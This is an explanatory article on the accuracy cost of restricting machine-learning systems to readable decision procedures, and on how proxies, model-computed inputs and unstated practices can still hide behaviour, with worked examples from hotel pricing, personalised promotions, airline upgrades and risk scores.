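# Restricting AI systems to fixed, inspectable decision procedures: what it costs and whether hidden behaviour returns

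## What it means to fix an AI system's decision procedure

Developers usually build a machine-learning system without writing down the steps that lead from inputs to decisions. They feed past cases to an algorithm, which adjusts thousands or billions of internal numbers until the outputs fit those cases. Developers can instead pick a form that people can read, such as a short decision tree (a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a decision), a one-sentence rule, a price table or a small program, and let the algorithm choose only among procedures of that form. This restriction raises the questions of how much performance is lost and whether behaviour that nobody can read off the procedure returns in some other way.

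Pricing makes a convenient example. Suppose a hotel (an invented one) wants to set the nightly price of a room. It could train a neural network on its sales records, give the network a hundred facts about each booking, from the date to the guest's phone model, and charge whatever number comes out. Or it could use the same records to fill in the last column of this list:

| Weekend? | Under 7 days ahead? | Under 10 rooms left? | Price (€) |
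|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 80 |
| no | no | yes | 95 |
| no | yes | no | 75 |
| no | yes | yes | 120 |
| yes | no | no | 110 |
| yes | no | yes | 130 |
| yes | yes | no | 105 |
| yes | yes | yes | 170 |

An overseer can check the whole list and see that nobody pays more than €170. The guest's phone model doesn't affect the price, because the list has no column for it. Booking late saves €5 when the hotel has plenty of rooms and costs €25 or €40 more when it is nearly full.

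With the network, she can try out bookings, compare average prices between groups of guests, and cap the output. The cap guarantees a maximum price but doesn't determine what each guest pays below it. She cannot check every case. *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2026) points out that a complete table of a model's behaviour grows exponentially with the number of inputs. A hundred yes-or-no inputs give 2^100 rows, or about 10^30. Checks that avoid listing every case face a related difficulty. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) proves, under standard assumptions, that certain questions about a model's decisions are strictly easier to compute for tree-like models than for neural networks.

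A decision procedure is the complete set of steps that turns a system's inputs into a decision. It is inspectable if a person can read it and follow every step from input to decision. A restricted system is a learned system that may decide only by a procedure whose form is fixed in advance. The hotel's list is a restricted system. The network is a black-box model, meaning that people can observe its outputs but cannot follow its internal steps.

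### The capability cost

The capability cost is what the restriction takes away, on one task and one measure of performance V:

capability cost = V(best unrestricted system found) − V(best restricted system found)

In *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020) do not define interpretability. They assume only that somebody has sorted the possible models into acceptable and unacceptable ones without looking at the training data, and they ask what happens when learning may use only the acceptable ones. Since the acceptable models are a subset of all the possible models, the best possible model is at least as good as the best acceptable one.

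But developers rarely find the best member of either set. They have too little data to identify it, or too little computing power to search for it. Write s(U) and s(R) for how far the systems they actually find fall short of the best available. Then

measured cost = [best in U − best in R] + s(R) − s(U)

Suppose the hotel's best possible network would earn €104,000 a month and its best possible list €101,000, a true gap of €3,000. One team spends months on a network that earns €103,000, then an afternoon on a list that earns €95,000. Another team has only six weeks of sales data. Its network fits chance patterns in that data and earns €98,000, while its carefully optimised list earns €100,000. Both teams calculate correctly, but the first reports a cost of €8,000 and the second a cost of minus €2,000.

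In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) questions whether it is fair to compare CART, a decision-tree algorithm from 1984, with a deep network from 2018. CART adds questions one at a time and then prunes the unhelpful ones. It uses rules of thumb at both stages and never searches for the best tree overall. Rudin writes that such methods might use 200 conditions where five would have been as accurate. Better trees exist, but finding them takes more computing time, up to a hundred times more for one optimised method in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026).

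Sometimes the only difficulty is finding a rule that fits the data. Dziugaite and colleagues give the case of a rule with three alternatives, each a bundle of conditions, such as "charge the high price if (A and B), or (C and D and E), or (F and G)". Even when some rule of this shape fits the data perfectly, no known method finds one efficiently in general, and most theorists believe that none exists. Learning becomes feasible if the same rule is rewritten as one long list of short conditions. This version makes identical decisions but is harder to read, since with 20 yes-or-no inputs the list can draw on 64,000 possible conditions.

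The loss in performance also depends on how tight the restriction is. In *The Price of Interpretability*, Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues (2019) look for the best-performing model at each permitted level of complexity, such as each number of splits in a tree. This produces a curve, so any single figure for the loss depends on the level of complexity chosen. The loss also varies across cases. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) reports a system for kidney allocation whose readable rules settled 93.5% of the test cases. Its average decision cost was 9.1% higher than that of XGBoost, a black-box method that combines many trees. Most of the increase came from kidneys for which only one of the system's two possible certifications applied. The rules added essentially nothing to the decision cost when both applied.

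### Fixed in form, frozen, deterministic, readable

These four words don't always apply together, though people often treat them as if they did. In the table below, a policy is a rule that assigns an action, such as a price, to every situation.

| Property | Meaning | A system with this property alone |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed in form | The procedure must belong to a form chosen in advance | A decision tree up to 30 questions deep that retrains nightly and draws its final price at random |
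| Frozen | The policy no longer changes through learning | A language model with final weights that samples its words at random and may reach a price by any reasoning |
| Deterministic | The same inputs give the same decision until someone changes the system | A neural network that always outputs its top-scoring price, retrains nightly and gains layers whenever engineers add them |
| Readable | A person can work through the text in reasonable time | A page of instructions, a table one week and a formula the next, that software relearns from sales and that ends in a coin toss |

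The hotel's list has all four properties on the day the overseer reads it. If the hotel refits the prices every night, the list keeps its form and stays readable, but it is no longer frozen, and the prices she inspected are no longer the ones the hotel charges.

People are too quick to call a model readable. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) proposes a strict test, which is that a person should be able to work through every calculation from the inputs in reasonable time. He argues that decision trees, rule lists and linear models are not inherently readable by this test. A deep enough tree may be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Following one case through 30 yes-or-no questions takes a few minutes, but a full tree of that depth has about a billion endings, so a person could check any single decision but not the whole policy. Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025)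 reach a similar conclusion in *Explanation Beyond Intuition*. By their criterion, a large regression model can fail and a sparse neural network can pass.

Barbiero and colleagues treat the ability to predict a system's outputs as necessary but not sufficient for interpretability, since a person may predict them well and still have the wrong idea of how the system works. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) calls the formal conditions that would be sufficient an open question. Practitioners can manage without an answer. *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing* (2025) favours letting experts in each industry list requirements and counting a model as interpretable only if it meets all of them.

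### Where behaviour can hide

Hidden behaviour is behaviour that matters to a system's overseers but that reading its stated procedure does not reveal. Even a system with a short, fully legible rule can have hidden behaviour in several places.

Behaviour can remain hidden in the inputs to an inspectable procedure. Most models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again use age and criminal history and make no explicit use of race, yet Rudin found both correlated with race in all her datasets. A rule that never mentions race can therefore still produce a racial disparity. Inputs can also be the outputs of other models. Suppose a hotel's list of rules includes the test "under 10 rooms left?" If the hotel replaces it with "demand score above 60?" and a neural network computes the score, the list is just as easy to read, but the network now determines part of the decision.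 Similarly, in networks whose predictions must pass through named concepts, a predicted concept can carry more information than its name suggests, which researchers call leakage.

Inspecting a rule also doesn't reveal why it was chosen. For many datasets, many different models perform about equally well, which the statistician Leo Breiman named the Rashomon effect. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) recounts the experience of Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac and found that all his models with between 27 and 36 characteristics did equally well on the test sample. When models are equally accurate, something other than accuracy determines which one is chosen, and the chosen rule doesn't show what that was. The training data also shape the rule. Lipton cites a model that gave pneumonia patients a lower risk of death if they also had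 asthma. Patients with asthma did die less often in the records, because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. A doctor would spot that line at once in a readable model, which is a real advantage, but the rule wouldn't show that the hospitals' treatment was the reason for it.

A third possibility is a gap between the stated procedure and the actual one. If the hotel's manager adds €20 on busy nights by telephone, the list is no longer the decision procedure. COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict rearrest, leaves out the seriousness of the current crime. Judges must account for that themselves, and Rudin suspects that many of them don't know this. The score also needs more than 130 factors to be typed in. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, independently of one another, about 73% of the forms will contain an error, compared with 3% if there were only three factors.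 The gap is widest when the stated procedure only approximates a black box. Such an approximation can hide the black box's faults or show faults it doesn't have. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model that imitated COMPAS and depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS depends on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history.

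Finally, behaviour can arise from the interaction of systems whose rules each look harmless. Suppose one hotel always charges 2% less than its neighbour, and the neighbour always charges 10% more than the first hotel. Each round of updates multiplies prices by 0.98 × 1.10 = 1.078, so they more than double after ten rounds. Economists worry about a subtler version, tacit collusion, in which firms hold prices above the competitive level without agreement or communication.

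### From expert systems to the dispute over accuracy

Readable decision procedures came before opaque ones. By 1928 the Burgess model was predicting how offenders would behave on release by giving them points for traits such as being a "ne'er do well". From the 1970s programmers wrote expert systems, which used handwritten if-then rules. In 1984 CART let computers learn such rules from data, as decision trees. Breiman, one of its inventors, later gave trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. He also invented the random forest, which combines many trees and predicts better but is far harder to read. His 2001 essay on the "two cultures" of statistics defended such methods, arguing that an algorithm should be as complicated as it needs to be and judged by its predictions. Neural networks later took this approach much further, especially with images and language.

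As black-box models spread into courts and hospitals, researchers built second models to explain them. Rudin argued against this approach in a May 2019 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. An explanation cannot match the original model everywhere, she argued, because if it did, it could replace the original. For high-stakes decisions, people should therefore build models that are "constrained in model form" from the start. She called it a myth that this necessarily reduces accuracy, at least for structured data with meaningful features, and evidence from criminal justice and medicine supports this claim. She also suggested a rule that would bar black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions where an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are.

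The opposing view is older and still common. "Accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods," Breiman wrote in 2001, and when Hoadley objected that his credit scores were both readable and accurate, Breiman treated them as an exception. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in their survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, rate rule sets, decision trees and linear models as low in accuracy on complex tasks but competitive on simpler ones. On this account, deep networks do better because they can capture what matters in high-dimensional data. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) describes the trade-off as a loss of expressivity, since a scientist who fits a formula chosen in advance can read the result but can't capture anything the formula is unable to express.

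According to *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024), a trade-off arises only when none of the accurate models is interpretable. Both camps could accept this condition, but they disagree about how often it is met. Rudin argues from the Rashomon effect that when outcomes are noisy, such as whether somebody will be arrested or a manhole will catch fire, so many models tie for best that some of them are probably simple. But she expects fewer ties when the right answer involves no chance, such as whether a photograph contains a chair, and she grants that enormously complex networks now dominate computer vision and language.

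## Readable rules for personalised prices and promotions

Whether a shopper buys at a given price is partly a matter of chance, so by Rudin's argument some simple pricing rule should do about as well as a complex one. But even when chance plays no part, a seller with a short price list can earn less than one who sets a different price for each customer. A small invented market shows how large this loss can be.

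A shop sells one product to four groups of equal size, whose members will pay at most $2, $3, $4 and $5. If the shop charges each group its maximum, everybody buys and the shop earns (2 + 3 + 4 + 5) / 4 = $3.50 per customer. If it must charge everyone the same, it has four sensible choices:

| Single price | Share who buy | Revenue per customer |
|---|---|---|
| $2 | 4/4 | $2.00 |
| $3 | 3/4 | $2.25 |
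| $4 | 2/4 | $2.00 |
| $5 | 1/4 | $1.25 |

The best single price is $3, which earns an average of $2.25 per customer. If the shop can ask one yes-or-no question, it can separate the two lower groups from the two higher ones. In the lower half, a price of $2 earns $2 per customer, while $3 sells to only half of them and earns $1.50. In the upper half, $4 earns $4 and $5 earns $2.50. The shop charges $2 and $4, and averages $3.00. The capability cost is $1.25 with a single price (36% of $3.50) and $0.50 with one question (14%). With a second question, the shop can charge all four prices and the capability cost falls to zero.

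The shop also needs to ask the right question. If the only available question separates the $2 and $4 groups from the $3 and $5 groups, the best two prices earn $2.50, a loss of 29%.

### Growing a price list from a demand model

Real sellers don't know the most each customer would pay. Their records show only the one price offered in each transaction and whether the customer bought. In *Model Distillation for Revenue Optimization*, Biggs, Sun and Ettl (2021) deal with this by training two models. The first, a black box they call the teacher, learns from these records to estimate f̂(x, p), the probability that a customer with features x buys at price p, including prices the seller never offered her. Sellers often charge more where customers are keener, which can make it look as if high prices cause sales. The teacher can correct for this if the records include everything that influenced both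 the price and the purchase.

The second model is the price list, a decision tree that the paper calls a prescriptive student tree. To choose its first question, the algorithm tries every feature and every threshold. Each candidate question divides the past customers into two sets. For each set S, the algorithm finds the single price that would earn the most according to the teacher:

R(S) = the maximum over p of Σ p · f̂(x, p), summed over the customers in S

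The algorithm keeps the question with the largest combined R for the two sets, then repeats the search inside each set until the tree is k questions deep. The tree has at most 2^k prices. In the four-group market, the algorithm would split between the $3 and $4 customers, because that split earns $3.00 and the other two possible splits earn $2.75.

A simpler idea is to compute the teacher's best price for every customer and train an ordinary regression tree to reproduce those prices. This would be distillation in its usual sense, in which a simple model learns to reproduce what a complex one has learned. It fails because a regression tree gives each group its average, and the average of several good prices can be a bad price. In the paper's example, half the customers will pay up to 10 and the other half up to 12. The average of the two best prices is 11, so the first half don't buy and revenue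 is 5.50 per customer. A tree that maximises revenue charges 10 and earns 10. The loss from averaging approaches 50% as the two groups get closer together, because the average is still just above what the lower group will pay. In the four-group market, averaging earns $1.75 with either one price or two.

Biggs and colleagues tried another shortcut. They simplified the teacher's demand estimates first and then looked for the best prices. In a simulated market where perfect pricing earns 3.49, this method earned 2.44 at depth three and at most 3.05 at any depth up to ten. The student tree earned about 3.4 at depth three. They suspect the shortcut earns less because it groups customers who are equally likely to buy, while setting prices requires grouping customers with the same best price.

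Their example of a finished list covers strawberries and has eight segments. Low-income families pay $1.49 a pound, single men with incomes below $125,000 pay $1.99, and high-income shoppers who don't rent their homes pay $2.99. Anyone reading the list can see that the shop sets prices by age, income and household type, and also by sex for people living alone. A manager or regulator might well object to these criteria, which would have been much harder to notice with the teacher alone.

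### How fast the loss shrinks with depth

The paper also proves a limit on what the tree gives up:

τ\*(x) f(x, τ\*(x)) − τ̂(x) f(x, τ̂(x)) ≤ 2^(1−k/d) L √d + 2K(n)

The left side is the regret for a customer with features x, which is the expected revenue at her best personalised price τ\*(x) minus the expected revenue at the tree's price τ̂(x). Here f(x, p) is the true probability that she buys at price p. On the right, k is the depth of the tree and d is the number of features, each scaled to run from 0 to 1. L is a constant such that, at any fixed price, two customers whose features lie a distance r apart differ in expected revenue by at most L·r. K(n) is the largest error in the teacher's estimate of f after training on n sales.

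The proof divides the space of possible customers into cubes with sides of 1/m. Two customers in the same cube are at most √d/m apart, so their expected revenues at any given price differ by at most L√d/m. Applying this bound once to the ideal price and once to the tree's price gives 2L√d/m. A tree of depth k has 2^k endings, enough for equal cubes with sides of about 2^(−k/d).

Biggs and colleagues write that this first term "decays rapidly" with depth, but that is true only when there are few features. Adding d levels, where d is the number of features, changes 2^(1−k/d) into 2^(−k/d), which halves the term. With two features, halving the term takes two more levels and makes the list of prices four times as long. With six features, it takes six more levels, so going from depth 4 to depth 10 lengthens the list from 16 prices to 1,024.

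The theorem guarantees only that a tree this good exists. The algorithm adds one question at a time, so it may not find that tree. The second term is slightly wrong as printed, because K(n) is an error in a probability and the proof adds it to revenue without multiplying by the price, which is correct only if prices are scaled to be at most 1.

### Simulated markets, strawberries and first-class seats

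The experimenters know the true demand in simulated markets, so they can compute what each price list would really earn. The table gives revenue per customer, averaged over trees one to five questions deep, with 5,000 past sales and ten runs at each depth. The personalisation tree and the causal trees are older methods that learn from the sales records without a teacher.

| Simulated market | Best possible | Student tree | Personalisation tree | Causal trees | Student tree's shortfall |
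|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple demand, random past prices | 3.28 | 3.19 | 3.07 | 3.13 | 3% |
| 20 features, of which 5 matter | 2.94 | 2.14 | 1.75 | 1.70 | 27% |
| Price sensitivity jumps with one feature | 3.42 | 3.34 | 3.20 | 3.21 | 2% |
| Price sensitivity jumps with two features | 3.49 | 3.36 | 3.13 | 3.24 | 4% |
| Simple demand, past prices followed demand | 3.35 | 3.26 | 3.11 | 3.06 | 3% |
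| Two features combine in a curve | 2.58 | 2.40 | 2.01 | 2.12 | 7% |

The large loss is in the market with 20 features, where price sensitivity depends on a weighted sum of five of them. A tree tests one feature at a time, so it needs many tests to approximate a sum. In the other markets the loss is small, and these figures overstate the loss in capability because they compare the tree with perfect knowledge of demand. A fairer comparison is with the teacher's own personalised prices. In the fourth market, trees with an average of 5.4 prices earned 3.37 and the teacher earned 3.39. Trees with about 25 prices earned 3.39 against the teacher's 3.37. The standard errors are between 0.01 and 0.02, so the experiment shows no clear loss in this market.

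The grocery results look more dramatic, but the evidence for them is weaker. Biggs and colleagues used two years of purchases by 2,500 households, published by the analytics firm Dunnhumby. Compared with the shop's existing prices, the student tree raised predicted revenue per customer by 67% for strawberries and 22% for milk. No shopper saw these prices. The revenue figures rely on a second model, of the same type as the teacher but trained on the other half of the data, to predict what people would have done. The data include only 3,373 strawberry purchases in 102,080 shopping trips. They also omit the price whenever a shopper didn't buy, so the researchers filled it in from recent sales, using a method that was right 83% of the time for strawberries and 77% for milk. The $1.49 price for low-income families is also puzzling, because the paper's appendix gives $1.99 as the lowest strawberry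 price in the records. If that is right, the teacher was predicting how people would respond to a price that never appeared in its data.

For an international airline, they priced first-class tickets using 1,144,099 observations. Airlines must file their pricing rules with a central publisher, the Airline Tariff Publishing Company (ATPCO), so the rules have to be readable. The trees were three or four questions deep for each route and used six features, compared with the teacher's 65. These included how early the customer booked and whether the trip included a Saturday night. The trees were trained on a tenth of the data, and a model trained on the rest predicted that they would beat the older tree methods and improve considerably on the airline's own prices.

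### A promotion rule in one sentence

An employee could look up a customer's price in a list of 16 but could hardly recite the list. Zhang (2025), in *Optimal Comprehensible Targeting*, asks for a rule that a sales representative could state in conversation and that is the whole policy. One example in the paper sends a promotion only to Chicago residents who have made no purchase for thirty days.

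Zhang builds such sentences from ordinary customer data. A yes-or-no column becomes a clause directly, and each value of a category becomes its own clause ("has an iPhone"). An amount of money becomes three clauses, "zero", "low" and "high". For November spending, 97% of customers spent nothing and count as "zero". The median among the rest was $129.99, so those who spent less count as "low" and those who spent more count as "high". A sentence can negate any clause and can join clauses with "and", "or" or "either but not both". Zhang mostly stops at five clauses because research on explanation suggests that people struggle to follow longer sentences.

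With c candidate clauses, there are 3^(ℓ−1) × (2c)^ℓ sentences of length ℓ. Fifty variables with three clauses each make c = 150, which gives 9 × 300³ = 243 million sentences of three clauses. Zhang estimated that checking them all would take more than three weeks. The study instead uses a greedy search, which finds the best single clause, then the best clause to add to it, and so on. For three clauses, this requires checking about 5,400 combinations, by the paper's count. The greedy search may miss the best sentence, so the study could overstate how much the restriction worsens results.

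The data come from a 2003 experiment in which an electronics and appliance retailer mailed a $10 coupon to a random half of 176,961 households. Because the coupons were assigned at random, we can estimate what a rule would have earned even though the retailer never used it. The estimate uses only the households that happened to be treated as the rule prescribes, and counts each of them twice to stand in for the half that were not. This is much stronger evidence than a model's prediction about strawberries. Zhang assumes a profit margin of 45% and a mailing cost of 37 cents, so a coupon pays for itself if it raises a household's spending by more than 0.37 / 0.45 = 82 cents. On average it raised spending by $2.68.

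The greedy search produced this rule: mail the coupon to customers who bought many items at Christmas over the last two years and did not spend heavily in spring, or who had low spending during last year's holiday promotion. On the fifth of the households that Zhang kept for testing, the policies earned these profits:

| Policy | Profit per customer | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network that learns whom to mail | $3.03 | $0.24 |
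| Neural network that first estimates the coupon's effect | $2.92 | $0.28 |
| Three-clause sentence | $2.80 | $0.27 |
| Causal forest (many trees that estimate the effect) | $2.78 | $0.26 |
| Policy tree, two questions deep | $2.72 | $0.25 |
| Lasso (a linear model) | $2.70 | $0.27 |
| Mail everyone | $2.42 | $0.23 |

The sentence earns 23 cents (7.5%) less than the best black box, a loss that Zhang calls the cost of explanation, and 38 cents more than mailing everyone. It keeps about 62% of what the black box gains by choosing whom to mail. The 23-cent difference is uncertain because it is smaller than the standard error of either profit figure, and the paper reports no statistically significant difference after three clauses. Zhang also chose the best black box by its score on the test households, which tends to overstate the winner's performance. Both points suggest that the true cost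 could be lower.

Zhang argues that the sentence captures much the same differences between customers as the network, only more coarsely. Their overlap doesn't support this well. They agree on 75.9% of customers, but each selects only about 18% for mailing, so two unrelated rules would agree on about 70% by chance. The sentence selects only a third of the customers the network selects. This looks more like the Rashomon effect, in which quite different rules perform about equally well. Which households get $10 off then depends heavily on which of these rules the firm adopts.

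### Simplifying a black box, or starting from the data

Zhang also built a sentence by simplifying the network. This procedure searches for the sentence whose decisions differ least from the network's, weighting each difference by the profit at stake. Its weakness is that it copies the network's mistakes. Suppose the network wrongly skips a customer on whom a coupon would earn $5. If a sentence selects her for the mailing, it earns the $5, but the procedure counts this as a $5 error. A search that maximises profit directly does not penalise a sentence for correcting the network's mistake.

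The simplified sentence earned $2.59 per customer, compared with $2.80 for the sentence learned directly. (The paper gives its cost of explanation as 53 cents, but the profits it lists differ by only 44 cents.) The direct search used 80% of the data, while the other method split that 80% evenly between training the network and simplifying it, so some of the 21-cent gap may come from the smaller samples. The paper's mathematical argument proves only that the sentence with the highest profit on a given set of customers is at least as profitable as any other sentence on those same customers. That sentence may have fitted chance patterns and do worse on new customers.

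This is compatible with the finding by Biggs and colleagues that trees did better with a teacher than without one, because the two studies use the black box for different things. Their student tree uses the teacher's estimates of what customers would do at each price to search for the most revenue. Like Zhang's direct search, it doesn't try to match the black box's decisions, and both studies found that matching them works badly.

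Whether a teacher helps probably depends on the data. Zhang tested two actions, each on a random half of a large sample, so the records alone gave a fair estimate of any rule's profit. Biggs and colleagues had many possible prices, which sellers had set with the customer in mind. When a tree divides such records into small groups, each group has few sales at each price, and chance can determine which price looks best. With up to about 160 groups in the fourth simulated market, the personalisation tree fell to 2.29 while the student tree stayed at 3.39. The teacher smooths out this noise, but it also brings its own errors into the price list, and the term 2K(n) measures these. The closest equivalent to a teacher in Zhang's study is the policy tree, which starts from a causal forest's estimates. It earned 4 cents less than a two-clause sentence learned directly, a difference far too small to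 show which approach is better.

### Setting the cost against a fine

Zhang uses the 23 cents to ask whether a firm would obey a law that requires it to explain its decisions. Some read the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) as giving people a right to an explanation, with fines of €20 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is larger. For a firm with 10 million customers, switching from the black box to the sentence would cost 10 million × $0.23 = $2.3 million for one month's promotion. Zhang takes a fine of $20 million, treating a euro as a dollar, and assumes that regulators enforce the law 10% of the time, which gives an expected fine of $2 million. The firm would therefore expect to save $300,000 by keeping the black box, so Zhang suggests that regulators might need larger fines or stricter enforcement.

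This conclusion is fragile. The loss and the expected fine would be equal at 20 cents per customer, only 3 cents below an estimate whose components have standard errors of about 25 cents. They would also be equal if the chance of enforcement were 11.5% instead of 10%. More importantly, Zhang doesn't specify what period the 10% covers, and multiplies the loss by twelve to get $27.6 million a year, but not the fine. If 10% is the chance per year, the expected fine is still $2 million and breaking the law is by far the cheaper choice. If it is the chance per month, the expected fines add up to $24 million a year and the decision is close again.

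The yearly figure also fits poorly with the assumption that the firm is small. A fine of €20 million is more than 4% of annual revenue only if that revenue is below €500 million. Mailing everyone brought in about $6.20 of sales per customer in December, or $62 million from 10 million customers. At that rate, annual sales would be $744 million, and 4% of that is nearly $30 million.

The comparison also assumes that a one-sentence rule removes all legal risk. Zhang grants that lawyers disagree about how the GDPR's wording applies to algorithms, and cites an article that denies the law contains any right to explanation. A court might also accept a tree with 16 endings, in which case the firm could comply with a rule less restrictive than a single sentence and might lose less.

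### A field trial with an airline

The Biggs and Zhang results come from simulations or old records. *Counterfactual Optimal Action Trees (COAT)* (Drissi, Ettl and colleagues, 2026) reports on a major airline that charged prices from a readable list for premium-seat upgrades for 17 weeks in 2023. The list set the markup over the economy fare.

COAT also has a teacher that estimates demand, but it builds the list by choosing whole rules together instead of adding one question at a time. Subramanian, Sun and colleagues (2022) had introduced this idea in *Constrained Prescriptive Trees via Column Generation*. Each rule specifies a value for each feature or skips it, then sets a price. There are too many possible rules to list, so the algorithm starts with a few and adds the missing rules that it calculates would increase revenue most. Finally, it selects a limited number of rules so that exactly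 one applies to each past customer. Choosing the rules together lets the airline impose conditions across them, such as requiring two one-way upgrades to cost at least as much as a round trip. The 2022 method handled a million records at a size equivalent to a tree of depth five. According to the paper, existing methods struggled beyond 100,000 records and depth two.

The airline allowed at most 50 rules per market, using features that it could publish through ATPCO. It couldn't randomise prices, because charging similar passengers different amounts raised legal and ethical problems. It used the new prices in 12 markets and kept the old ones in 30 others. Drissi and colleagues then compared the 12 with a weighted average of the 30 that had followed the same path as the 12 over the nine weeks before the trial. Upgrade revenue per booking was 6.9% higher than in this average. The gain rose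 from 0.5% in the first six weeks to 8.9% in the remaining eleven, which they attribute to weekly retraining on a growing range of prices. In a placebo test, a gain this large would have arisen by chance about 3% of the time.

Revenue per upgrade rose by 16.4%, and the paper describes a "modest decline" of 0.6% in the share of customers who upgraded. These figures fit together if the decline was 0.6 percentage points, or roughly 8% fewer upgrades, but not if it was a relative change, since revenue per booking would then have risen by almost 16%. The airline welcomed the decline because it left more premium seats for free upgrades to loyal customers.

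The trial shows that a list of 50 rules can beat the prices an airline used to set by hand, and the airline has kept the system in use. It doesn't show how much better an unrestricted model might have done, because the airline never tried one in the same markets. None of these studies examined how rivals would change their prices in response.

### What a readable price list can conceal

Zhang suggests that firms can audit a sentence to make sure it doesn't use protected traits. An audit of the wording will catch a rule that names the trait, as with the single men in the strawberry list. It won't catch a stand-in. Suppose a shop charges owners $2 and renters $3, half its customers rent, and 80% of renters but only 20% of owners belong to an ethnic minority. Minority customers then pay 0.8 × $3 + 0.2 × $2 = $2.80 on average, and the others pay $2.20. Nobody could work out this 60-cent gap from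 the list, because it depends on who rents. The list also doesn't show whether renting affects what people will pay or merely goes along with something that does. (How simple models affect fairness more generally is a matter for the scores used in courts, banks and hospitals.)

A teacher adds a complication because it may use features that the list omits. Subramanian and colleagues present this as an advantage: a firm can leave personal features out of its policy for privacy or fairness and still base prices on a teacher that uses them. In the airline trial, the teacher used passengers' loyalty status and past spending, but the published rules did not. If early weekday flights are filled with frequent flyers whose employers pay generously for travel, the rule for those flights will set a price fitted to them, although it mentions only a departure time. Removing the passenger data from the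 teacher might change little, because the sales records would still show that upgrades on these flights sell at high prices. The airline also deliberately used an old and well-known stand-in, charging more for trips without a weekend stay because business travellers tend to take them.

Drissi and colleagues limited how often the new prices could rise above or fall below the old ones, and they describe these limits as protection against unfairness. Because the limits apply to totals, a list could satisfy them even if nearly all the increases fell on one group of passengers.

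Even plain words can mislead. In Zhang's sentence, "low spending" means spending something, but less than the median spender. Few customers would guess that it excludes people who spent nothing, who belong to a separate category, "zero". The paper says low spenders may have forgotten about the store or gone elsewhere that year, though by its own definition they had bought something during the promotion. Zhang does rule out a more serious abuse of wording, similar to the hotel's "demand score", in which the single clause "mail her if her estimated response is above 82 cents" can reproduce the black box exactly if a neural network supplies the estimate.

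Finally, the list may not determine what the customer pays. The airline's rules set only the markup over the economy fare, and its existing revenue-management system set the fare itself. The airline also kept adjusting upgrade prices according to how many seats were left. A passenger who had all 50 rules could therefore look up the markup for her flight but not work out the price she was shown.

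## Readable models for scoring people and cases

Banks, courts and hospitals score people using tables much like a shop's sales records. Each row describes one person, with columns such as age, income or earlier arrests, and an outcome, such as whether the person repaid a loan. A score only has to predict the outcome, so any capability lost by using a readable model is measured in accuracy instead of revenue.

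### Rule lists, points scores and additive models

A rule list is a series of if-then rules that a person reads from the top, stopping at the first one that applies. Rudin's 2018 paper prints this one, which an algorithm learned from the records of defendants in Florida:

- If the defendant is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the defendant is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
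- Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

The list is about as accurate as COMPAS, and anyone can use it without a computer. Its oddities are also plain to any reader, such as the prediction for a man with no record changing from "arrest" to "no arrest" on his 21st birthday.

A points score adds up small whole numbers. Gage and colleagues published one, CHADS2, in 2001 to estimate the risk of stroke in patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. The doctor gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or over, and two points for an earlier stroke. Patients with no points had strokes at a rate of 1.9% a year, those with two points 4.0%, and those with all six 18.2%. The score has only one step for age, so 75 counts the same as 95.

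An additive model replaces the points with curves, one for each column. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability p, it calculates

log(p / (1 − p)) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_d(x_d)

Suppose a bank's model for defaults has b = −2.0 and these two (invented) curves:

| Debt payments as share of income | Adds | Years in current job | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.5 | under 1 | +0.6 |
| 30% | 0 | 1 to 5 | 0 |
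| 50% | +1.2 | over 5 | −0.4 |

An applicant who spends half her income on debt and has just changed jobs gets a score of −2.0 + 1.2 + 0.6 = −0.2, which corresponds to a 45% chance of default. After six years in the job, her chance would be 23%. Explainable Boosting Machines (EBMs) are additive models that build each curve out of many small steps, and they can include a few terms for pairs of columns. Without such terms, an additive model can't represent an interaction. If heavy debt were dangerous only for people in new jobs, the debt curve would still have to add the same 1.2 for everyone with that much debt.

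### Readable models compared with each other

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compares readable methods on 216 real datasets, 137 where the outcome is a number (regression) and 79 where it is yes or no (classification). The paper counts sixteen methods, nine for regression and seven for classification, but four are in both groups, so only twelve are distinct. One of them, k-nearest neighbours, is hard to call readable. It predicts from the most similar past cases, so anyone who wants to follow it needs the whole dataset.

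The researchers trained each method on half of a dataset, chose its settings on a quarter and tested it on the remaining quarter, and did this four times. They limited decision trees to a depth of six questions. They scored regression models by R², the share of the variation in outcomes that a model explains, and classification models by the F1 score, which combines the share of a model's "yes" predictions that are right with the share of actual "yes" cases it finds.

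In regression, EBMs ranked first, followed by symbolic regression (which searches for a short formula), additive models built from small neural networks, and linear models with squares and products of the columns. Plain linear models and single trees did worse. The raw scores of EBMs and symbolic regression did not differ significantly, so a one-line formula could predict nearly as well as an EBM's set of curves.

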